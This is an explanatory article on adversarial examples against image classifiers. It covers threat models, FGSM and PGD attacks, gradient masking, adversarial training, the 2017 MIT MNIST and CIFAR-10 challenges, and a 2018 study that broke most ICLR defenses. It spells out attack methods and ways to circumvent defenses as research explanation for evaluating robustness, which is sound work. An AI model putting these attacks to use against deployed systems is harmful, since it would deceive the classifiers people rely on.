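# Why adversarial training survived attacks that broke most other defenses against adversarial examples

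## Adversarial examples, types of defense, and what counts as a break

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an imperceptible layer of noise changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints the example, in which GoogLeNet labels the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

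Adversarial training is a defense against such inputs. During training, an attack alters the images to fool the model, which then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Other proposed defenses clean an image before classification, add randomness, or try to detect tampering. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that few defenses had withstood attacks adapted to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, listed adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Explaining why it survived requires being precise about what a defender claims and what would disprove that claim.

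### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker's goal is. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can paint over the picture. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Because targeted attacks are harder, robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim.

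A threat model's perturbation set is the set of changes it allows. Much of the evidence on defenses comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. In an ordinary image file each number is an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most eight steps up or down. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The allowed images form a cube around the original image, which the literature calls an ℓ∞ ball.

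A change of eight steps out of 255 is about 3% of the range, so it should not alter the image's true label. But each of the 3,072 values can take seventeen possible settings, which gives 17^3072 permitted images. That number has more than 3,700 digits, far too many images for anyone to check.

The ℓ∞ ball is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the changes people can't see. Mucsányi and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is invisible to people but can move it far outside the ball, while faint noise on a smooth surface can be plainly visible and still lie inside it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but defend it because it is exact and because a classifier that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

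An attacker in the white-box setting knows the model, its weights and its defense. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, whose owners guard the weights. They study attackers who instead build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that these also fool the real one. The white-box assumption is still the better test of a defense, because robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the other way round. Cryptographers likewise assume that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key. A defender may also keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input. A single random vector added to every output would be a poor secret, since an attacker can recover it by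 subtraction.

Knowledge of a defense matters only if the attacker uses it. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defense after the defender has fully specified it. Running last year's best attack with its default settings is not adaptive, because its designers tuned it on last year's defenses.

### Two gradient attacks and robust accuracy

Most white-box attacks work by raising the model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses this list once:

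x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The result x′ is the image with each value moved by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

If the loss is a linear function of the image, using only the sign of the gradient gives the best possible step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so every value should move as far as the limit allows. The small effects then add up. Suppose each value has a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01 (an invented figure). A step of 8/255 on a single value raises the loss by about 0.0003, while the same step on all 3,072 values, each in the direction that increases the loss, raises it by almost 1. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly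 cancel out.

Real networks are not straight-line functions, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size, usually well below ε. Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a red value starts at 120, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four updates bring the value to 128, a fifth brings it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The attack also clips values to the range from 0 to 255 so that the result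 remains an image. Attackers often start PGD from a random point in the ball and repeat it from several others, since a single run can get stuck.

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced a public leaderboard of defended models in *RobustBench*, note that for balls of this kind the problem is NP-hard even with a single-layer network. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack they try, so one successful attack is enough for an image to count as a failure. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

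### Gradient masking

How far the reported figure exceeds the true one depends on how well the attack works against that model, and an attack that follows gradients can fail even when adversarial examples exist. For example, an input might be a single number, originally 0, that the attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.1 from −1 to 0.6, then jumps to 3 and stays there up to 1, and the model gives a wrong label wherever the loss is 3. The gradient at 0 is zero, and so is its sign, so the PGD update never moves the input, no matter how many steps it runs. The attacker concludes that the model is robust at this input, although a fifth of the permitted interval fools it. A random start would land in that fifth one time in five, but with 3,072 dimensions instead of one, the inputs that fool the model can fill so little of the permitted ball that random starts never land on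 one.

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. An effective defense would lower the model's loss on those examples. Masking leaves the loss high and removes the slope that an attack would follow to reach them. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), defenses that depend on masking "target weaknesses in some attacks, rather than eliminating adversarial examples".

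The flat curve is easy to produce. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary undefended network, rounding each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The picture barely changes and the network is as easy to fool as before, but the gradient is now zero almost everywhere. Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a large constant doesn't change the predicted label, but can push that label's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. They found nearly this situation in a published CIFAR-10 model. PGD had little success against it until they divided the scores by a constant, which sharply reduced the measured robustness.

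Gradient masking can occur even when the loss is not flat. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient steps get stuck. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defense's design necessarily causes masking.

An attacker who suspects masking can attack without using the defended network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) demonstrates this on defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training images. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network. A second, undefended network was then trained to imitate the first one's answers, and the distilled network misclassified images that FGSM produced using the imitation, at every strength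 of distillation tested. The less informed attack did better than the white-box one, which should not happen when gradients are useful.

### Types of defense

Adversarial training changes only a model's weights, so the finished model runs like any other. For each batch of training images, an attack searches for the allowed change that most raises the current model's loss (the inner maximization), and the training step then lowers the loss on the altered images (the outer minimization). With T attack steps per batch, this takes at least T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. It also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. For 96 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average drop of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same or a closely related architecture.

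Preprocessing defenses alter the image before the classifier receives it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colors, or deleting random pixels and filling the gaps. The hope is that this will destroy the small adversarial changes. Purification is a more ambitious version that tries to reconstruct the image as it was before the attack, sometimes by running a new optimization loop for every input.

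Randomized defenses randomly transform the image or alter the network each time the model runs. A gradient computed on one run can be wrong for the next, so an attacker has to average gradients over many runs.

Detectors leave the classifier unchanged and try to flag adversarial inputs, which the system then rejects. The attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. The system also rejects any harmless image that the detector flags by mistake, and a fair evaluation has to count those rejections against the defense.

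Certified methods prove that, for a given input, no change within the limit can alter the predicted label. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Certified methods usually require a lot of computation or cover only small changes.

Preprocessing, purification, randomization and detection are all inference-time defenses, meaning they add a step when someone uses the model. That step often makes gradients unreliable. Croce and colleagues exclude models from the RobustBench leaderboard if they have zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop at inference, because no standard attack evaluates such models reliably. As a result, the leaderboard consists mostly of adversarially trained models. Bunzel counts 98 models on its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track and treats them all as adversarially trained. The most robust of them scores 93.6% on unaltered images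 and 75.28% under attack. These scores show how far adversarial training has come, but not whether it beats the types of defense that the rules exclude.

### Measuring a break

Two measures describe what a later attack does to a published claim. Points lost is the claimed robust accuracy minus the accuracy under the later attack, in percentage points. Share retained is the later figure divided by the claimed one. Three invented cases:

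| Claimed robust accuracy | Under the later attack | Points lost | Share of the claim retained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 3 | 94% | claim stands, slightly reduced |
| 80% | 30% | 50 | 37.5% | refuted, no collapse |
| 60% | 0% | 60 | 0% | refuted, with collapse |

A claim counts as refuted when a later attack within the same threat model lowers the claimed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. This threshold is a convention, and Croce and Hein used the same one to identify the models whose published figures had fallen furthest. A defense collapses when its accuracy under attack falls to about that of an undefended model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is roughly zero, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing because the attacker steers the model towards wrong answers. If a defense's claimed accuracy of 80% falls to 30%, the claim is badly wrong, but the defense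 has not collapsed because it still has some robustness that an undefended model lacks. The share of claimed accuracy that a defense retains also reveals failures that the 10-point threshold misses, such as a claim of 9% that falls to zero.

The later attack must stay within the defender's stated limits. If a defender claims robustness to changes of ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance) up to 1.5, adversarial examples that exceed 1.5 or obey a different limit may show that the defense is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues would not count them as a break.
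Showing that a defense's reported robustness is wrong also doesn't show that the underlying technique can't work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacks a series of published defenses but says that some versions of the same techniques may well improve robustness.

### Why failed attacks prove little

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. One successful attack therefore refutes a claim of robustness. Failed attacks can't prove the claim, however many there are, because each could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor, and the one-number example above shows how alike these can look from outside. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because people make correctable mistakes in applying them.

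CLEVER was one attempt to get around this. It samples gradients near an input and uses them to estimate how large a change the model can withstand. Goodfellow showed that his staircase defeats it, because every sampled gradient is zero and a fully vulnerable network therefore gets an excellent score. He wrote, "An estimate of a bound is not a bound". Only a certificate proves a bound, and Carlini and colleagues observe that the proof covers only the inputs that someone has checked.

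For a defense without a certificate, then, failed attacks are evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence varies. If ten nearly identical attacks fail, the last nine add little to the first. A failed attack is much stronger evidence when the attacker studied the defense, designed the attack for it and had a strong incentive to break it.

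## The PGD-trained networks of 2017 and their public challenges

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues at MIT trained two image classifiers on PGD examples and publicly invited other researchers to break them. One classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other classified handwritten digits from MNIST, where each image is 28 × 28 grayscale pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Attackers worked on the MNIST network for about four years and lowered its measured accuracy by less than two points. They lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by three points.

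### Training against the current weights

The method starts from a formula for what a robust classifier should achieve:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set, δ is one perturbation in S, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The max is the inner maximization. The min is the outer minimization, over the weights θ, which keeps the average of the worst losses low. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

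The formula doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model, including changes that only a future attack would find. Earlier defenders had mostly designed their defenses against attacks they already knew.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step goes like this:

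1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, pick a random point in its ball and run PGD from there against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images as if they were ordinary training images.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, then start again with a new batch.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On MNIST, they used forty steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball from its center. One random start per image is enough because each image is used many times during training, with a new start each time.

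In PGD training, the attack runs again after every weight update, so any weakness that PGD can find in the current model raises the loss, and the next update adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A model trained on a fixed set of altered images could learn those images and stay vulnerable to all others.

PGD returns a point with high loss, but not necessarily the highest in the ball. The training loss can therefore fall either because the adversarial examples are gone or because PGD has stopped finding them, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. When Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step FGSM examples with a large ε, the network still had adversarial examples, but FGSM no longer found them.

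### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Step 3 needs some justification. The worst altered image depends on the weights, so it changes when the weights change, but the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, says when this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed change can produce when the weights are θ. If the loss is smooth in θ and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

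∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. For a tiny change in the weights, φ changes as the loss does with δ* held fixed, so the update doesn't need to account for how δ* changes.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one.

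A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. Madry et al. respond by considering a smaller region S′ in which that local maximum is the highest point, and the theorem then applies to an attacker who has to stay inside S′. This shows that the update helps against the adversarial example PGD found, but not that it helps against a worse one elsewhere in the ball.

The paper also claims that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, but this can fail when several changes tie for worst. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the attacker has only two options, with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ. At θ = 0 they tie at 1. If training uses the first option, the gradient is 1, and the update lowers θ, say to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the worst-case loss rises to 1.1 because the second option is now worse. In this example θ = 0 was already the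 best weight, but with more weights the same failure can occur where there is still room to improve. The proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The support for it comes from experiments on both datasets, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

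### A linear classifier with an exact worst case

With a linear classifier, the inner maximization has an exact solution, which makes it easy to see what successful adversarial training does to a model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right. The worst allowed change is a single FGSM step, which costs the model ε times the absolute value of the weight for each feature. This gives

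worst-case margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

An invented image has label +1, one strong feature of size 1 and a hundred weak features of size 0.05. All the weights are 1 and ε is 0.1. The clean margin is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 101, so the attack subtracts 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 and leaves a margin of −4.1. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.9, but each weak feature drops from 0.05 to −0.05, which changes their total contribution from +5 to −5.

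If training sets the hundred weak weights to zero, the clean margin is only 1, but the ℓ1 norm is also 1, so the margin under attack is 0.9. In this model, a feature with weight 1 adds its size to the clean margin, and an attack can subtract ε. A feature smaller than ε therefore lowers the margin under attack.

The weak features are still informative, so a model that ignores them makes avoidable mistakes. Suppose the strong feature points to the wrong label on one image in ten, while the weak features always point to the right one. With all the weights at 1, the margin on such an image is −1 + 5 = 4, so the model gets every unaltered image right. Under attack, it gets every image wrong. With the weak weights at zero, it gets 90% right with or without an attack. The robust model loses ten percentage points of clean accuracy because it ignores correct evidence that an attacker could reverse.

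The larger of the two CIFAR-10 architectures in the paper shows a similar trade-off. With ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly and 3.5% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% after PGD training. The linear model shows that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable even when training finds the best robust weights, though deep networks may also lose accuracy for other reasons.

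For a deep network the margin formula holds only approximately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, derive the matching result for the loss, showing that, to a first approximation, one PGD step raises it by the step size times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. They therefore describe PGD training as ordinary training plus a penalty on that norm at the points the attack visits. A small gradient is then ambiguous in the same way as the training loss. It can mean that the model barely reacts to small changes, or that its loss is flat where the attack searches and high elsewhere.

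### The search for higher losses

To find out how close PGD gets to the true inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five test images from each dataset, starting from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image. They let every run continue until the loss stopped rising, and they tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball and lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height.

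From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients of the loss but no higher derivatives, would reach a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compared this limit on the attacker to the assumption in cryptography that an enemy has limited computing power. They also argued that first-order attacks included all the attacks then in use, since researchers solve most optimization problems in machine learning with first-order methods.

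They acknowledge that the experiment can't exclude an isolated peak that is much higher. A hundred thousand starting points is very few in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. A narrow range of losses also doesn't show by itself that an attack works. On an undefended network behind Goodfellow's staircase function, PGD would never leave its starting point, and the final losses would probably also lie close together, near the loss of the unaltered image. It is some reassurance that the same procedure reached high losses on ordinary networks, but it could still be failing on the adversarially trained ones.

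Having many peaks of similar height also makes the problem with ties more likely to matter in practice. When many changes to an input are almost equally bad, an update against one of them may do little about the others or make them worse. Training loss still fell steadily, which suggests that this didn't stop the method from working.

Even small differences between peaks can affect robust accuracy, because a slightly higher peak can change the prediction for an image close to the boundary between two labels. In the paper's tests, the MNIST network scored 93.2% under a single PGD run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% under the 7-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under 20 steps. A figure from one short run of PGD can therefore be several points too high, even for a truly robust network.

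### Network capacity

A robust classifier also needs more capacity, which roughly means more adjustable weights. A straight line may separate two groups of points on a plane. But if a square around each point must also lie entirely on the correct side, the boundary may have to bend around the squares, and a model that can draw only straight lines will fail.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a very small network. The smallest networks learned to recognize digits with ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Larger networks learned to classify attacked images, and their worst-case loss fell as their size increased.

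On CIFAR-10 the group compared a standard network with a version that had layers ten times as wide. After PGD training, the wider network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 79.4% for the smaller one. Under 20-step PGD the scores were 45.8% and 43.7%, so most of the gain from the extra width was in accuracy on unaltered images. Without adversarial training, the extra width helped very little against the same attack, with the wider network scoring 3.5% and the smaller one 0.8%.

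### The rules of the challenges

For the first challenge, *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network with their method and kept its weights secret. They released the training code, the architecture and two other trained networks, one adversarially trained and one not. They also published a digest of the secret weights, a short string computed from the file, so that when the weights came out later, anyone could check that the organizers hadn't swapped the network.

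Each entry was a file with altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organizers checked that the file obeyed the limit, ran the secret network on it and reported the accuracy. This avoided disputes about whether an attack had stayed within the threat model.

The limit of 0.3 allows large changes to an image. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform gray, and no classifier could tell them apart.

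The earliest entries are the organizers' own, dated June 28, 2017. Attackers did not have the weights, so they had to work with substitute networks. On July 5, Florian Tramèr lowered the network's accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD on three adversarially trained copies of it. On September 25, an attack called AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes to the images, lowered it to 92.76%. The organizers extended the deadline to October 15, released the weights on October 19, and opened a white-box leaderboard on November 6.

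The CIFAR-10 challenge followed the same format and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255. The secret phase began in July, and Madry, Makelov and colleagues listed only their own attacks for it in *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017). The best of these ran PGD on the public adversarially trained network and reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%. They released the secret network's weights on December 10, 2017.

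### White-box attacks from 2017 to 2021

The table lists some of the white-box results. It also includes results from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together in 2020 and ran on both networks.

| Network | Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nov 6, 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| MNIST | Nov 6, 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| MNIST | Nov 6, 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
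| MNIST | May 23, 2018 | First-order attack with the best target label for each image | 88.85% |
| MNIST | Aug 13, 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| MNIST | Feb 28, 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| MNIST | Aug 28, 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| MNIST | Jan 14, 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| MNIST | Feb 15, 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% |
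| MNIST | 2020 | AutoAttack | 88.50% |
| MNIST | Oct 28, 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| MNIST | Aug 30, 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 10, 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dec 10, 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Aug 21, 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Aug 24, 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

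On the white-box leaderboard, the MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell from 89.62% to 88.00%, a difference of 162 of the 10,000 test images. About half of the drop had come by August 2018, and the other 0.79 points came over the next three years. Nine people submitted the twelve outside entries, and the organizers stopped accepting new ones in May 2022.

The organizers' own restarts lowered the network's accuracy more than all the later attacks together. One run of 100-step PGD left it at 92.52%, and taking the best of 50 runs lowered this to 89.62%. If the organizers had published 92.52% as their claim, the later loss would have been 4.52 points instead of 1.62. How far a claimed accuracy later falls depends partly on how hard the defenders attacked their own model before publishing.

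On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy under attack by 3.00 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which leaves 93.6% of the original figure. But the 47.04% came from a single run of PGD. Tianhang Zheng lowered it to 45.21% in 2018 by allowing ten restarts, and his Distributionally Adversarial Attack reached 44.71%. AutoAttack improved on that by 0.67 points. On the MNIST network, AutoAttack did slightly worse than several attacks already on the leaderboard, though it needed no tuning.

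Stronger attacks than AutoAttack have since appeared, and they would probably lower the CIFAR-10 figure a little further. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, describes one that also uses the outputs of a network's intermediate layers. The paper doesn't test it on the 2017 network, but on four later CIFAR-10 networks trained with close variants of PGD training, it lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.14 points more than AutoAttack did, using roughly twelve times the computation. A similar effect on the 2017 network would leave it with about 43.9% accuracy.

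Both networks have therefore stayed far from the 10-point loss that counts as a refutation. This result holds only for the stated ℓ∞ limits, since neither challenge covered changes measured in other norms.

### Attacks that don't follow gradients

A skeptic could object that the networks were trained to resist PGD, and that most of the attacks that did little better were similar to it. If training had only masked the networks' gradients, many of these attacks would fail for the same reason.

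Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a good test of this objection because it uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and uses the model's output scores to decide which ones to keep. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 53.10%, while the two PGD variants in AutoAttack, which do use gradients, lowered it to 44.75% and 44.28%. Gradients were clearly useful to the attacker, since the attacks that used them lowered accuracy by a further eight to nine points.

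The transfer results also suggest that the network's gradients were not misleading. PGD run directly on the CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 47.04%, while attacks built on a substitute network reduced it only to 63.39%. Against defensive distillation, which did have misleading gradients, attacks built on a substitute had worked better than FGSM run directly on the defended network.

Another check is to replace the loss function, which can reveal a model whose scores are so large that the usual gradient rounds to zero. Here it made almost no difference: the model's accuracy under PGD was 47.04% with the usual loss and 47.76% with one that compares the raw scores directly. The usual signs of masking are therefore absent, but this doesn't prove that 44% is the true robust accuracy. A random search is a weak attack in 3,072 dimensions, and it could miss the same adversarial examples as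 PGD.

On the MNIST network, by contrast, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while each PGD variant reduced it only to 90.57%. For each PGD variant, Square Attack must therefore have fooled the network on at least 200 images where that variant had failed, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The masking was mild, however, and better starting points overcame it. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) introduced Output Diversified Initialization, which picks starting points that spread out the model's output scores, whereas ordinary PGD picks random pixel values. In January 2020, a Square Attack entry had reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%. A month later, PGD with Output Diversified Initialization reduced it to 88.13%. A gradient-based attack could therefore do at least as well as random search if it started from suitable points.

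Mądry and colleagues had already found a likely cause inside their MNIST networks. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, the adversarially trained networks used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold, outputting zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. If a pixel is more than ε below the threshold, no change the attacker is allowed to make to it has any effect.

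Thresholds can produce real robustness and masking at the same time. With a threshold of 0.4, a black pixel (value 0) can rise only to 0.3, so the filter removes the change completely. A dark gray pixel of 0.2 can rise to 0.5 and cross the threshold, but the filter's output is flat at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the pixel. A random start might happen to lift it over the threshold, and a search that tries large changes would find the crossing easily. Thresholds would also explain why the network's accuracy dropped sharply once Mądry and colleagues allowed changes slightly larger than 0.3, since all the black background pixels may then become useful to the attacker at once.

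MNIST is unusually well suited to this trick. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model first rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can flip only that 6%, or about 47 pixels out of 784. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had 88.6% accuracy under a repeated version of FGSM. The adversarially trained network achieved almost the same accuracy, but against a much more thorough series of attacks.

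Mądry and colleagues had less success with this approach. They tried to copy the thresholds and other features of their trained networks by hand into models without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. The details of the construction evidently matter a lot.

Zheng and colleagues tested a related idea on both datasets. They put a smoothed staircase function in front of a network and trained it on images with random noise, using no adversarial examples. On MNIST, its accuracy was 98.49% under ordinary PGD and 87.32% under an attack designed to get around the staircase. The lower figure was within two points of the PGD-trained network's accuracy under the best attack known at the time, which gave them some reason to answer the question in their title with "Probably No". On CIFAR-10, their model's accuracy was 78.01% under ordinary PGD but only 34.43%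 under the adapted attack. The PGD-trained network in their comparison scored 46.62%.

Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so thresholds protect them much less than they protect black-and-white digits. The CIFAR-10 network is therefore better evidence that adversarial training can produce robustness that simpler tricks do not, even though its accuracy under attack is half that of the MNIST network.

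## Nine ICLR 2018 defenses attacked in one study

Many people attacked the MIT networks because their makers had invited them to. A fair comparison with other defenses needs the same people to attack all of them with similar care. Athalye and colleagues came closest to this in early 2018, when they attacked nine defenses accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven were much less robust than in their designers' tests, and six of those had almost no robustness. The two that were as robust as claimed were both forms of adversarial training.

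### Selection and results

The study covered every accepted paper that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, so the attackers didn't choose targets for being weak. It excluded two certified defenses and one that was claimed to be robust only against attackers who can't see the weights. It included a paper on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), although LID was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense.

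The attackers tested each defense under its own threat model, using its designers' dataset and limit on how much an image could change. All the attacks were white-box, although the attackers didn't know the random numbers that a randomized defense would draw. Each attack ran until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attackers had to produce a randomly chosen target label, because confusing two breeds of dog would prove little.

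| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Limit | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on fresh PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on stored examples from an earlier network and on new one-step examples | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% | 15% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
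| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Combines the two | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.01 on the designers' scale | over 60% | 0% |
| LID | Flags images by their distances to other images | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | none | 2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | tested with one gradient step only | 0% |
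| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one that a generator can draw | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 per pixel | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

The ℓ∞ limits are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is the usual 8/255. Comparing accuracies between rows is risky because the datasets and limits differ, except for PGD training and PixelDefend. Their designers each claimed 46% accuracy on the same photographs under the same limit, and the same three people attacked both. They reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, but did no better against PGD training than Mądry and colleagues had in their own attacks.

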